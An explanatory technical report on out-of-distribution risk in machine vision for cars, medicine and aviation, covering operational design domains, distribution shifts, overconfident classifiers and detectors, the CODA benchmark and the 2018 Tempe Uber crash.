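# Unseen objects and widened operating scope: out-of-distribution risk in safety-critical machine vision

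## Training data, operating domain and where a model works

Machine vision uses cameras and software to work out what a scene contains. Cars use it to find other road users, clinics use it to read scans, and researchers are testing it for finding runways during landing. A wrong answer in any of these uses can injure someone. Nearly all such systems today are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on example images. No set of examples, however large, can include every scene a system might encounter. A car may meet a kind of object that nobody labelled during its development, or its operator may send it into conditions the examples did not include, such as another country, a faster class of road or a snowy winter. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution, or OOD, although they do not agree on exactly what the term covers.

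### What the models output

An image classifier takes a whole image and returns one category. This category is always one that occurred in training, as Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021). An object detector can handle images that contain several objects. For each object it finds, it returns a rectangle around the object, a class label and a confidence score, and the software discards detections that score below a threshold the developer sets. A segmentation model gives a class label to every pixel, so a street photograph becomes a map of road, pavement, car and sky.

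In their standard form, all three have a fixed list of classes because people label the training images from a list that the developers settled before training began. The network has one numerical output for each class, and training adjusts the network until the output for the correct class tends to be the highest. A network with outputs for car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian has no output for a horse. To add one, the developers have to collect labelled pictures of horses and train the network again.

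### The training distribution and ways of leaving it

The theory behind these models treats each image $x$, together with its correct label $y$, as a random draw from a probability distribution $p(x,y)$, the training distribution. For a typical road dataset, $p(x,y)$ is fairly high for a hatchback in daylight with the label "car" and close to zero for an overturned hatchback in a river. The distribution represents whatever process put certain cameras on certain vehicles in certain towns during certain months, and nobody can write it down. Developers have only a finite number of image-label pairs, which they assume are independent draws from it. A well-built model usually performs about as well on new draws as on its test set, but developers can't expect this when the new images come from another distribution.

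The distribution splits into two factors, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each kind of image occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ gives the correct label for a given image.

In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The standard road example is a model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Dark images become more common, but the correct label for an image of a car is still "car".

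A semantic shift is a change in what the images contain, especially new classes. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, number the known labels 1 to $K$ and call it a semantic shift when an input's true label is not among them. A llama on the road is a semantic shift for a detector whose only animal labels are dog, cow and horse.

A corruption shift degrades the image without changing its content or correct label. For example, an out-of-focus lens blurs every car in view, but the correct label for each is still "car". By the formula above, this is also a covariate shift, and most papers classify it as one. The separate name is useful because a blurred photograph of a familiar street is very different from a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar one.

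### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work, as distinct from the distribution of the data used to train it. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard on driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats it, defining the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". Those conditions include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A draft United Nations technical regulation would require manufacturers to describe the ODD of an automated driving system. According to the law firm Sidley, the description would have to cover geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits,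 weather, lighting and other road users.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for an operational domain for the whole system and a separate operational design domain (ODD) for its machine-learning component. The two need not match. For example, a pilot would describe the conditions of a landing by position, speed and weather, but a vision component receives only an image, so its relevant limits may be brightness or contrast.

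An ODD sets a boundary but doesn't specify how often anything inside it occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A customer wants to know its accuracy in Germany. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%, while another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both test sets are within the ODD because they contain only photographs of cats and dogs. At the actual German ratio, which Wiesbrock puts at roughly three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Likewise, a car that moves from a town with few cyclists to one with many may have a different error rate, even if its ODD is unchanged and every image looks ordinary.

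### World, domain, model and gaps

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the world, the ODD and the model as nested regions. The outermost region, W, holds everything the system could encounter. C, the ODD, lies inside W. M, the part of the ODD that the trained model covers, lies inside C and has holes, which they label B. Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car for the European market.

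| Where the sign falls | Example | Origin of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| In W, outside C | A Chinese traffic sign | The makers did not design the system for it |
| In C, outside M | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | Too little data, or faulty data |
| In a hole B inside M | A sign that the model failed to learn | The training process or the model's structure |

A sign can go unlearned because developers choose the training settings that give the best overall score, and one sign among dozens contributes very little to that score. The model may therefore get that sign wrong under the chosen settings. More photographs may not fix this, although they are the obvious fix for the rare sign. For the Chinese sign, the makers can either keep the car out of China or redesign it to handle the sign. They lose that choice if the car has no limits on where it may drive (level 5 on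 the SAE scale), because C then equals W. A Chinese sign absent from that car's training data is a case of missing data.

### Model scope

The region M is a loose notion, since the drawing leaves open what it means for a model to cover something. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, supply a stricter one. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to an image $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ for the correct answer. The model scope is then

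$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

the set of all inputs on which the model is right. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, adopt the definition and set it beside the ODD and the training distribution. They also describe the scope more loosely as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, and for an object detector some such looseness is unavoidable, because a predicted rectangle hardly ever matches the true one exactly. The usual yardstick is the area where the two rectangles overlap divided by the total area they cover between them. Most applications accept 0.5; Dario and colleagues demanded 0.7 in their runway-detection experiment. Raising the bar shrinks the scope without any change in the model.

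Each trained model has its own scope, so two networks trained on the same images have different scopes if their weights differ. Developers cannot map a model's scope in full because they would need the correct answer for every possible image, so they estimate it by testing.

ODD, training distribution and model scope overlap only in part. An input can lie inside the ODD and still be OOD, because an ODD is a short written description and a training set is a collection of pictures from particular days. A combine harvester, a fallen mattress and a funeral procession all fit the description "public roads in this county, in daylight", even if none of them appears in the training images. Training images can also fall outside the ODD. Of the 12,212 training images in the runway dataset that Dario and colleagues used, only about 64% fell within the ODD they had written for the task. *Relating System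 Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore treats "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" as separate requirements, and requires the surrounding system to pass on only inputs that meet both.

A model can also be right about an OOD input. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and measured a trained classifier's accuracy. It was 93.7% on the unaltered images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. So even when the pictures were badly washed out, more than a third were inside the model scope. Researchers call this generalisation, and it is much of the reason that learned vision is useful. About 6% of the unaltered test images were outside the scope, even though they were as familiar as new images can be. These are in-distribution errors, and a check for unfamiliar inputs would not be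 expected to stop them.

New classes are the exception. Guérin and colleagues point out that a classifier cannot generalise to a class it has no label for, because it cannot output the correct answer. The error may not cause harm, however. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) ties a model's competence to how the rest of the machine uses its output. On that view, a car that labels a moose "cow" and brakes has misclassified the animal but behaved acceptably.

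### Two terms with unstable meanings

Guérin and colleagues find no principled way to decide whether the brightened photographs become OOD at a factor of 2 or of 4, and they conclude that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. Sinha and colleagues likewise report that the field has no generally agreed definition of OOD. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work takes OOD to mean new classes, while some includes covariate shift. The survey also offers a definition close to "outside the model scope", which covers inputs to which the model cannot generalise or its makers do not want it to. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) criticises the common test procedure because it counts every validation image with a known label as in-distribution, even if the model cannot recognise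 it, and leaves out shifted inputs of known classes.

Whether an object belongs to a new class can depend on the model's label list. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate novel classes with a model that identifies dogs but fails on a new type of dog. That dog belongs to a new class if the labels are breeds, but to a known class with an unusual appearance if the only label is "dog".

From here on, an input is OOD if the training distribution would never, or almost never, have produced it. OOD therefore describes data, while "outside the model scope" describes a model's answers. Hodge and colleagues' unlearned sign is in-distribution by this definition but outside the model scope, although they count it as OOD with respect to the model. Their rare sign is near the border, because "almost never" has no exact threshold. It may well cause trouble however it is classified, since Sinha and colleagues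 note that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when training and operation share exactly the same distribution.

"Label shift" has at least three meanings in current use. Sinha and colleagues use it for a change in $p(y)$, the frequency of the classes, while the members of each class look the same. Their example is a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the term with the arrival of a new class. Jaziri and colleagues say it mostly reflects later handling of the data, such as reweighting classes or mislabelling. From here on, this report uses "label shift" only for a change in class frequencies and calls the arrival of a new class a semantic shift.

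### An unseen class, a widened scope, or both

A model in use can encounter data outside the developers' sample in two ways. An unseen class is a kind of object for which the model has no label and had no labelled training examples. A widened scope is operation in places or conditions beyond those the developers sampled for training and testing.

Unseen objects and widened operating scope can each occur without the other. If a llama escapes onto a road that the car has driven every day for a year, the street, light and traffic all match the training data and the operational design domain (ODD) is unchanged, but the model has no label for the llama.

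Suppose instead that a car designed for American roads is imported into Britain, a case Hodge and colleagues mention, and meets only cars, lorries and pedestrians. The model has a label for every object, so a correct answer is always available. But the weather, road layout and mix of vehicle models differ from those in the sample, so the old test results cannot show whether the model still gives correct answers. Objects and conditions may also occur at different frequencies, which can change the overall error rate even on images that would be ordinary on American roads.

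The written ODD does not reliably show whether the scope has widened. The imported car has left its ODD without anyone rewriting it. An operator whose ODD is "urban roads, daylight, up to 50 km/h" can add a new city without changing that text. A company may also rewrite the ODD before it collects the data.

An unseen object and a widened operating scope occur together when a detector trained on German roads is used in India and encounters an auto-rickshaw, a three-wheeled taxi for which it has no label. If the detector misses it, the cause may be the missing class, the unfamiliar street, or both, and a tester cannot determine which from one failure. To separate the causes, the tester would need images of auto-rickshaws on German roads and of familiar cars on Indian roads.

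## What a vision system does with an object class it was never taught

A classifier whose only labels are car, pedestrian and bicycle must assign one of them to a photograph of an auto-rickshaw. A detector with the same labels may mislabel the auto-rickshaw or fail to detect it.

### How a classifier arrives at a confident wrong answer

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score $s_k$ for each of its $K$ classes. Most classifiers turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

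$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model outputs the class with the largest probability, and engineers usually call that probability the model's confidence. Here are the results for three sets of invented scores.

| Input | Scores (car, pedestrian, bicycle) | Car | Pedestrian | Bicycle |
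|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 8, 1, 0 | 99.88% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| A mattress, which resembles none of the classes | 3, 2.5, 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| An auto-rickshaw, which resembles a car | 7, 1, 0 | 99.66% | 0.25% | 0.09% |

The classifier labels all three "car". A developer could catch the mattress by rejecting any answer below, say, 90% confidence. That rule would not catch the auto-rickshaw, whose confidence is only about 0.2 percentage points below the real car's. A threshold strict enough to reject the auto-rickshaw would also reject real cars that scored slightly lower than the one in the table.

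Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. Scores of 1, −5 and −6 therefore give the same probabilities as 7, 1 and 0, although the evidence for "car" is much weaker in the first case. This is why some of the novelty scores used to detect unfamiliar objects are calculated from the raw scores.

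### How a detector decides that a region is background

A detector has to find objects before it can classify them. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design from 2015, works in two stages. First, a region proposal network uses a score called objectness to pick out rectangles that seem likely to contain an object. The second stage classifies each rectangle and adjusts its edges. One-stage detectors such as RetinaNet and the YOLO family score a dense grid of rectangles directly. Both designs produce far more candidate rectangles than there are objects, so a detector has to be good at rejecting most of the rectangles.

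Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, sort detectors by how they reject regions. Faster R-CNN adds a background class, so its softmax covers $K+1$ outputs. Suppose the background score is 6 for both the mattress and the auto-rickshaw. The probability of "car" then falls to 4.5% for the mattress and 72.9% for the auto-rickshaw. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the detector draws no box around the mattress but draws one labelled "car" around the auto-rickshaw.

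RetinaNet has no background class. It uses each class's score, $s_k$, to compute a separate probability, $1/(1+e^{-s_k})$, and these probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If three classes have scores of −4, −5 and −6, all three probabilities are below 2%, whereas softmax without a background class would give the first class 66.5%. RetinaNet can therefore give every class a low probability, but nothing guarantees that it will do so for a kind of object that was not in its training data.

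YOLO detectors compute an objectness score as well as class scores. YOLO's designers presented objectness as the probability that a region contains one of the known objects. Dhamija and colleagues found that the score is also high for many unknown objects, and they suggest reading it as "generic objectness". A high score at least means that the detector has responded to something in the region.

The background class causes a problem of its own because of how annotators label the training images. They draw boxes only around objects on the developers' list. If traffic cones are not on the list, a cone in the middle of a training image has no box, and the training procedure treats the region around it as an example of background. For such a region the usual training loss is $L = -\log p_b$, where $p_b$ is the probability of background. Differentiating it with respect to the score of any object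 class $k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k.$$

Each training step lowers a wrong class's score in proportion to the probability the network assigned to that class. If the network gives an unlabelled cone a 70% probability of being a car, the step lowers the "car" score strongly; at 1%, it hardly changes the score. Over many images, the network learns to classify cones as background. The region proposal network learns from the same boxes, so it also learns to ignore cones. This is useful when a cone is stacked behind a fence but dangerous when it is in the vehicle's lane.

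If no training image contains an elephant, a detector's response to one depends on which learned patterns the elephant happens to match. Dhamija and colleagues distinguish known unknowns, which a detector can learn to ignore because they appear in training images, from unknown unknowns, which appear only in use. They consider it unrealistic to expect a background class to reject unknown unknowns, because there are infinitely many kinds of object and a dataset can sample only a few.

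### Missed, mislabelled or unstable

A detector outputs nothing for an object if every box around it scores below the threshold. The planning software then gets no sign that anything is there. Many novelty scores can't help, because they are computed only for boxes that the detector outputs.

When a detector mislabels an object from a class it was never taught, it draws a box around the object and labels it with a class it knows. The opening illustration in Dhamija and colleagues' paper shows how detectors label an elephant after training on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection with no elephant label. Faster R-CNN outputs "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet outputs "cow" with 0.77. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (Han, 2022) shows the same failure with a zebra, which Faster R-CNN confidently labels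 "horse". These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the failure is.

A wrong name can be harmless, as with the moose labelled "cow". *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. The car may drive through if the network fails to recognise the sign, but it still stops if the network confuses the sign with another that requires a stop.

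The third outcome appears only over several video frames. The detector finds the object, but the label changes or the box comes and goes. In the example above, the auto-rickshaw had a "car" score of 7 and passed the threshold with 72.9%. If a slightly different viewing angle lowers the score to 5.5, the probability drops to 37.5% and the box disappears. If an object's two highest class scores are nearly equal, its label can switch between those classes. Most driving software estimates an object's speed and direction by linking its positions over time, so an unstable label can do harm even if the object has a box in every frame.

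### Why confidence can be high far from the data

A classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its classes, including regions where it had no training examples. Miller (2021), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, describes open-space risk as the portion of this space that the classifier labels as known although it is far from the known training data. Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the idea a formula in 2013. Let $f(x)=1$ if the classifier accepts $x$ as a known class and 0 otherwise, let $\mathcal{O}$ be the region far from the training data, and let $S$ be a large ball that contains both $\mathcal{O}$ and the data. Then

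$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}.$$

For example, suppose the inputs are points on a plane, all the training data lie within distance 1 of the centre, and the classifier accepts everything to the right of a vertical line through the centre. Within a circle of radius $R$, the share of the accepted area that lies outside the data is $1 - 1/R^2$. This share is 99% for a radius of 10 and approaches 100% as the circle grows. If the classifier instead rejected points more than 1.1 from the centre, the share would be about 17% however large the circle. According to Dhamija and colleagues, neither a background class nor separate class probabilities bound open-space risk.

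Open-space risk measures volume without weighting it by how often the images in it occur. Almost all possible images are visual noise that no camera will ever record, so a classifier can have a large open-space risk without making frequent errors on the road. But a large open-space risk means that nothing in the classifier's design makes it reject unfamiliar inputs.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for a very common type of network, built from linear layers and ReLUs. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region $l$, the scores follow one linear formula, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where $V^l$ has one row for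 each class.

The proof starts from an input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that the input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. As there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on the score of each class is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

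where $v_k$ is the row for class $k$. Every score now changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate pulls steadily away from the others. Softmax depends on the gaps between scores, so the confidence in that class approaches 100%.

Suppose the three rates are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and the constants $a_k$ are equal. The probability of the leading class rises from 66.5% at $\alpha = 10$ to 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$, although the input has only moved further from the training data.

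The theorem requires that no region's $V^l$ has two identical rows, since the scores of two classes with the same row would never move further apart. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result holds for "almost any" starting input because a few exact ties are possible. It does not hold for radial basis function networks, where each score is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from the training examples. The scores therefore become nearly equal, and a three-class model gives each class a probability of about a third.

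A more serious limit for cameras is that pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Multiplying an image by 100 takes it outside that range, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the CIFAR-10 network still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%.

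"Far" in the theorem doesn't mean "unfamiliar." A sharp photograph of a zebra on a road has normal pixel values and may be close to photographs of horses. A detector calls it a horse because of that resemblance, not because of the effect the theorem describes. Mathematical remedies for far-away inputs may not help with the zebra either. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks this class dominates the original ones far from the data, but that guarantee concerns distant inputs.

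Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on ordinary pictures, which is more relevant to unseen objects. Their standard CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test images. It averaged 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, none of which belonged to its ten classes, and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred other categories. An even split among the ten classes would have given 10%. The drop in confidence carries some information, since a random CIFAR-10 test image got a higher confidence than a random house number 85% of the time. But the two groups overlap too much for a simple threshold to separate them cleanly.

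They then retrained the network with noise as half of its training images. For each noise image, the procedure searched for a nearby version that produced the highest confidence and penalised the network for that confidence. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, with almost no change in accuracy on the original task. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 76.4%, and on photographs of classrooms it rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.5%. Training against noise therefore helped with only one of the three sets of unfamiliar photographs. On the road, the unseen objects that cause trouble are likely to be those that share shapes and textures with known ones.

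A medical image classifier normally has no background class, so it labels an unlisted skin condition as one of the listed ones. If the closest match is a harmless condition, the error could delay treatment. Hein and colleagues cite a 2017 study of disease detection by Leibig and colleagues as one report of classifiers giving high-confidence predictions on inputs far from their training data. They also cite it as evidence that methods that make confidence more reliable on familiar images do not work for finding unfamiliar ones.

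### Measurements on real roads

Dhamija and colleagues argue that the usual detection tests overestimate real-world performance. Those tests penalise false detections but don't distinguish a box around an unknown object from one around a random patch of texture. Using their own protocol, which tests detectors on classes absent from training, they conclude that detectors often assign unknown objects to known classes with high confidence, even when the training included a background class. More recent benchmarks also count how often a detector misses an unknown object entirely.

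Researchers on automated driving call unusual objects and situations corner cases. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a semantic corner case as one in which the object's label and the part of the image that shows the object both have a probability near zero in the training data, but the image as a whole does not. An auto-rickshaw on a German street fits this definition well because the street is ordinary and only the rickshaw is new.

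*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a test set of such objects from real driving. Its 1,500 scenes come from three existing datasets, which were recorded in Germany, Singapore and China and together contain more than a million scenes. An object qualified if it blocked the car's path, or was about to, and was either of an uncommon class or an unusual example of a common one. The set has 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, and more than 90% of the objects belong to classes that driving datasets usually leave out. Traffic cones and barriers make up the majority of the objects.

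The researchers used CODA to test detectors trained on three other large driving datasets, SODA10M, BDD100K and Waymo's. They measured average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over a range of requirements for how much its box must overlap the true one. For the main result they ignored the detector's class labels, so a cone detected as a "car" counted as found.

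| Detector | Training data | Recall on its own test data | Recall on CODA | Recall on CODA with 0.5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7% | 11.9% | 25.2% |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8% | 10.1% | 19.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | SODA10M | 46.9% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 16.4% |

The best average was 12.8%. The figure is low partly because the measure required accurate boxes. When an overlap of 0.5 was enough, the best detector found about a quarter of the objects. The other three quarters still had no adequate box under any label, so missing objects was a bigger problem in this test than misnaming them.

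Faster R-CNN probably misses most of these objects because its first stage, the region proposal network, never places an adequate rectangle around them. Li and colleagues tested this network separately, with up to 1,000 rectangles per image. The version trained on BDD100K had a recall of 10.6%, almost the same as the complete detector's 10.7%. If the second stage had been discarding good proposals, the first stage would have had a much higher recall. One would expect this failure if training had taught the proposal network to treat the objects as background.

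ORE, the detector from *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, 2021), can label an object "unknown". It is built on Faster R-CNN and found somewhat more of the CODA objects than standard Faster R-CNN trained on the same data. But its recall for uncommon classes was 3.4%, counting only boxes it marked "unknown", so adding the label did not solve the problem of finding the object.

The 12.8% figure may understate how well these detectors would detect unseen objects in general. For most of the scenes, Li and colleagues used another detector to remove objects it recognised as common, which left a disproportionate number of difficult objects in the test set. The detectors were also trained on other datasets, so the streets were unfamiliar. Recall on common classes such as cars and pedestrians fell by more than 21% on average, so the missing labels can't account for the whole drop.

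RetinaNet trained on BDD100K had a longer list of labels, which included some objects that CODA counts as uncommon. Li and colleagues credit the longer list for the better results, but point out that nobody can label every kind of object found on a road.

The detectors in the test date from 2015 to 2021 and worked on single images. Their scores don't measure the miss rate of a car in service in 2026, because such a car may combine newer networks with video, several cameras and other sensors.

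### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed record of what the car's software did. The software had classes for both pedestrians and bicyclists. The car was on an approved route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and the darkness and the car's speed were within Uber's limits. The crash therefore involved a known class in a context that the designers had not planned for. It is relevant to unseen objects because it shows what can happen after a system detects something but can't settle on a label.

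The software used lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras to label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the label and the tracking history, the list of places where it had detected the object. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It assumed an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history.

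| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
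| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar. The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road the whole time, but the software ignored her earlier positions whenever it gave her a new label. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car.

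The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not provide for. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross, but only if it had kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian.

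An earlier prediction could have given the car enough room to stop. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and made it build up gradually. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any system delay. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 23 metres remained, which was too short even if the car had immediately braked at the permitted maximum.

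Other design decisions made things worse. When the software recognised the emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory-fitted system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

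The safety driver was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. The unstable label was therefore one of several failures that had to occur together for the crash to happen as it did.

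Whether a crossing pedestrian counts as unusual for a vision system depends partly on the system's design. Schmidt and colleagues list a known object in an unusual location separately from a new kind of object. They note that a known object in an unusual location can act like an unknown one if the model depends on location, but is not a corner case if the model does not. Uber's software depended on location both to label pedestrians and to predict their paths.

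The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber changed its software after the crash so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed and no longer waited a second before emergency braking. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version and reported that it labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation was Uber's own, and the new version included other changes, so the result does not show how much the tracking fix contributed. The fix still clearly helps with objects the software cannot name, since it can follow where an object is going while the label keeps changing. Detectors that look for obstacles without naming their class go further, because they do not need a label.

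## What changes when the operating environment outgrows the sampled one

The weaker CODA results on cars and pedestrians suggest that a car that moves to a new city can start making mistakes even if its detector has a label for every object there.

### Four effects of a new place

Familiar objects can look different in a new place, even though the same labels still apply. Cars are larger on average in the United States than in Germany, and pedestrians in a cold city wear thick coats and hoods.

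Familiar objects can also appear in unfamiliar surroundings or combinations. A network may learn to use the background as evidence for an object's class, because the two often occur together in the training images. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a household robot that recognises cooking utensils partly by the kitchen around them, and so could fail to recognise a pan left on a sofa. Similarly, a detector trained where cyclists keep to the edge of the road might do worse in a city where they ride in the middle.

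A new place also changes how often things occur. It may have more pedestrians, fewer lorries or longer nights, even if each one looks much like those in the training data. Some places also have new classes of object, such as kangaroos in Australia.

Most moves to a new environment combine several of these effects. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data from new places, times and users, includes photographs from motion-activated cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. Models have to identify the animal in each photograph from 182 species. The training images come from more than 200 of these camera traps, and the test images come from others. Light, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the mix of animals all vary from trap to trap, and models tend to do poorly on images from new traps. A drop in the overall score doesn't show which of these differences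 caused it. Developers need to know the cause because they can correct for changed class frequencies with arithmetic, while a new class requires new labels.

### Changed frequencies and old thresholds

Suppose a detector estimates the probability that each region of an image contains a pedestrian. In the old city, 10% of regions contain one, and the detector's probabilities are accurate. The developers set the threshold at 50%. In the new city, 30% of regions contain a pedestrian, but pedestrians and everything else look the same as before.

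The detector's probabilities are now too low, because they include the old city's 10% as a starting assumption. Bayes' rule gives the correction. If $\pi$ is the share of regions that contain a pedestrian, then

$$\frac{p_{new}}{1-p_{new}} = \frac{p_{old}}{1-p_{old}} \times \frac{\pi_{new}/(1-\pi_{new})}{\pi_{old}/(1-\pi_{old})}.$$

The last factor is (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), or about 3.9. A region that the detector rates at 21% therefore has about an even chance of containing a pedestrian in the new city. With the old threshold, the software discards every region rated between 21% and 50%, although each is more likely than not to contain a pedestrian.

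The opposite move causes false alarms. If only 1% of the regions in the new city contain a pedestrian, the factor is 1/11, and a region rated at 90% has a 45% chance of containing one. The car would brake for many empty patches of road.

Neither error requires an unusual image, so checking inputs one at a time for unfamiliarity would miss both. The repair is easy once the developers know the new frequency, which they can estimate from a fairly small labelled sample if the class is common.

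This is label shift, which differs slightly from covariate shift because $p(y \mid x)$ changes. For a dim shape that could be a person or a post, the correct probability of "person" is higher in a city with more people.

### Reweighting and where it stops working

Covariate shift has a similar correction, called importance weighting. The developers want the model's average error in the new place, but they have labelled images only from the old one. Let $L(f(x),y)$ be the cost of the model's answer $f(x)$ when the correct label is $y$. Since $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both places,

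$$\mathbb{E}_{new}[L] = \int L\,p_{new}(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_{train}\!\left[\frac{p_{new}(x)}{p_{train}(x)}\,L\right].$$

The developers can therefore average the loss over the old images, provided they multiply each image's loss by the ratio $w(x) = p_{new}(x)/p_{train}(x)$. They can use the same weights in training, so that images more common in the new place have more influence on the network.

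For example, suppose 90% of the old images are from daytime, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are from night, with an error rate of 8%. The average error rate is 2.6%. If images from the new place are half day and half night, the weights are 0.56 for day and 5 for night. The weighted average is then 5%, which is the correct error rate for the new place, and calculating it requires no labeled images from there.

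Now suppose that the new place has 40% day, 40% night and 20% snow, and that the training data contain no snow. The ratio for a snowy image has zero in the denominator. In practice the software won't report a division by zero, because the old set has no snowy images to weight, and the calculation leaves snow out. Day and night together contribute 4 percentage points of error. Snow contributes anything from 0 to 20, so the true error rate is between 4% and 24%, and no weighting of the old images can narrow that range.

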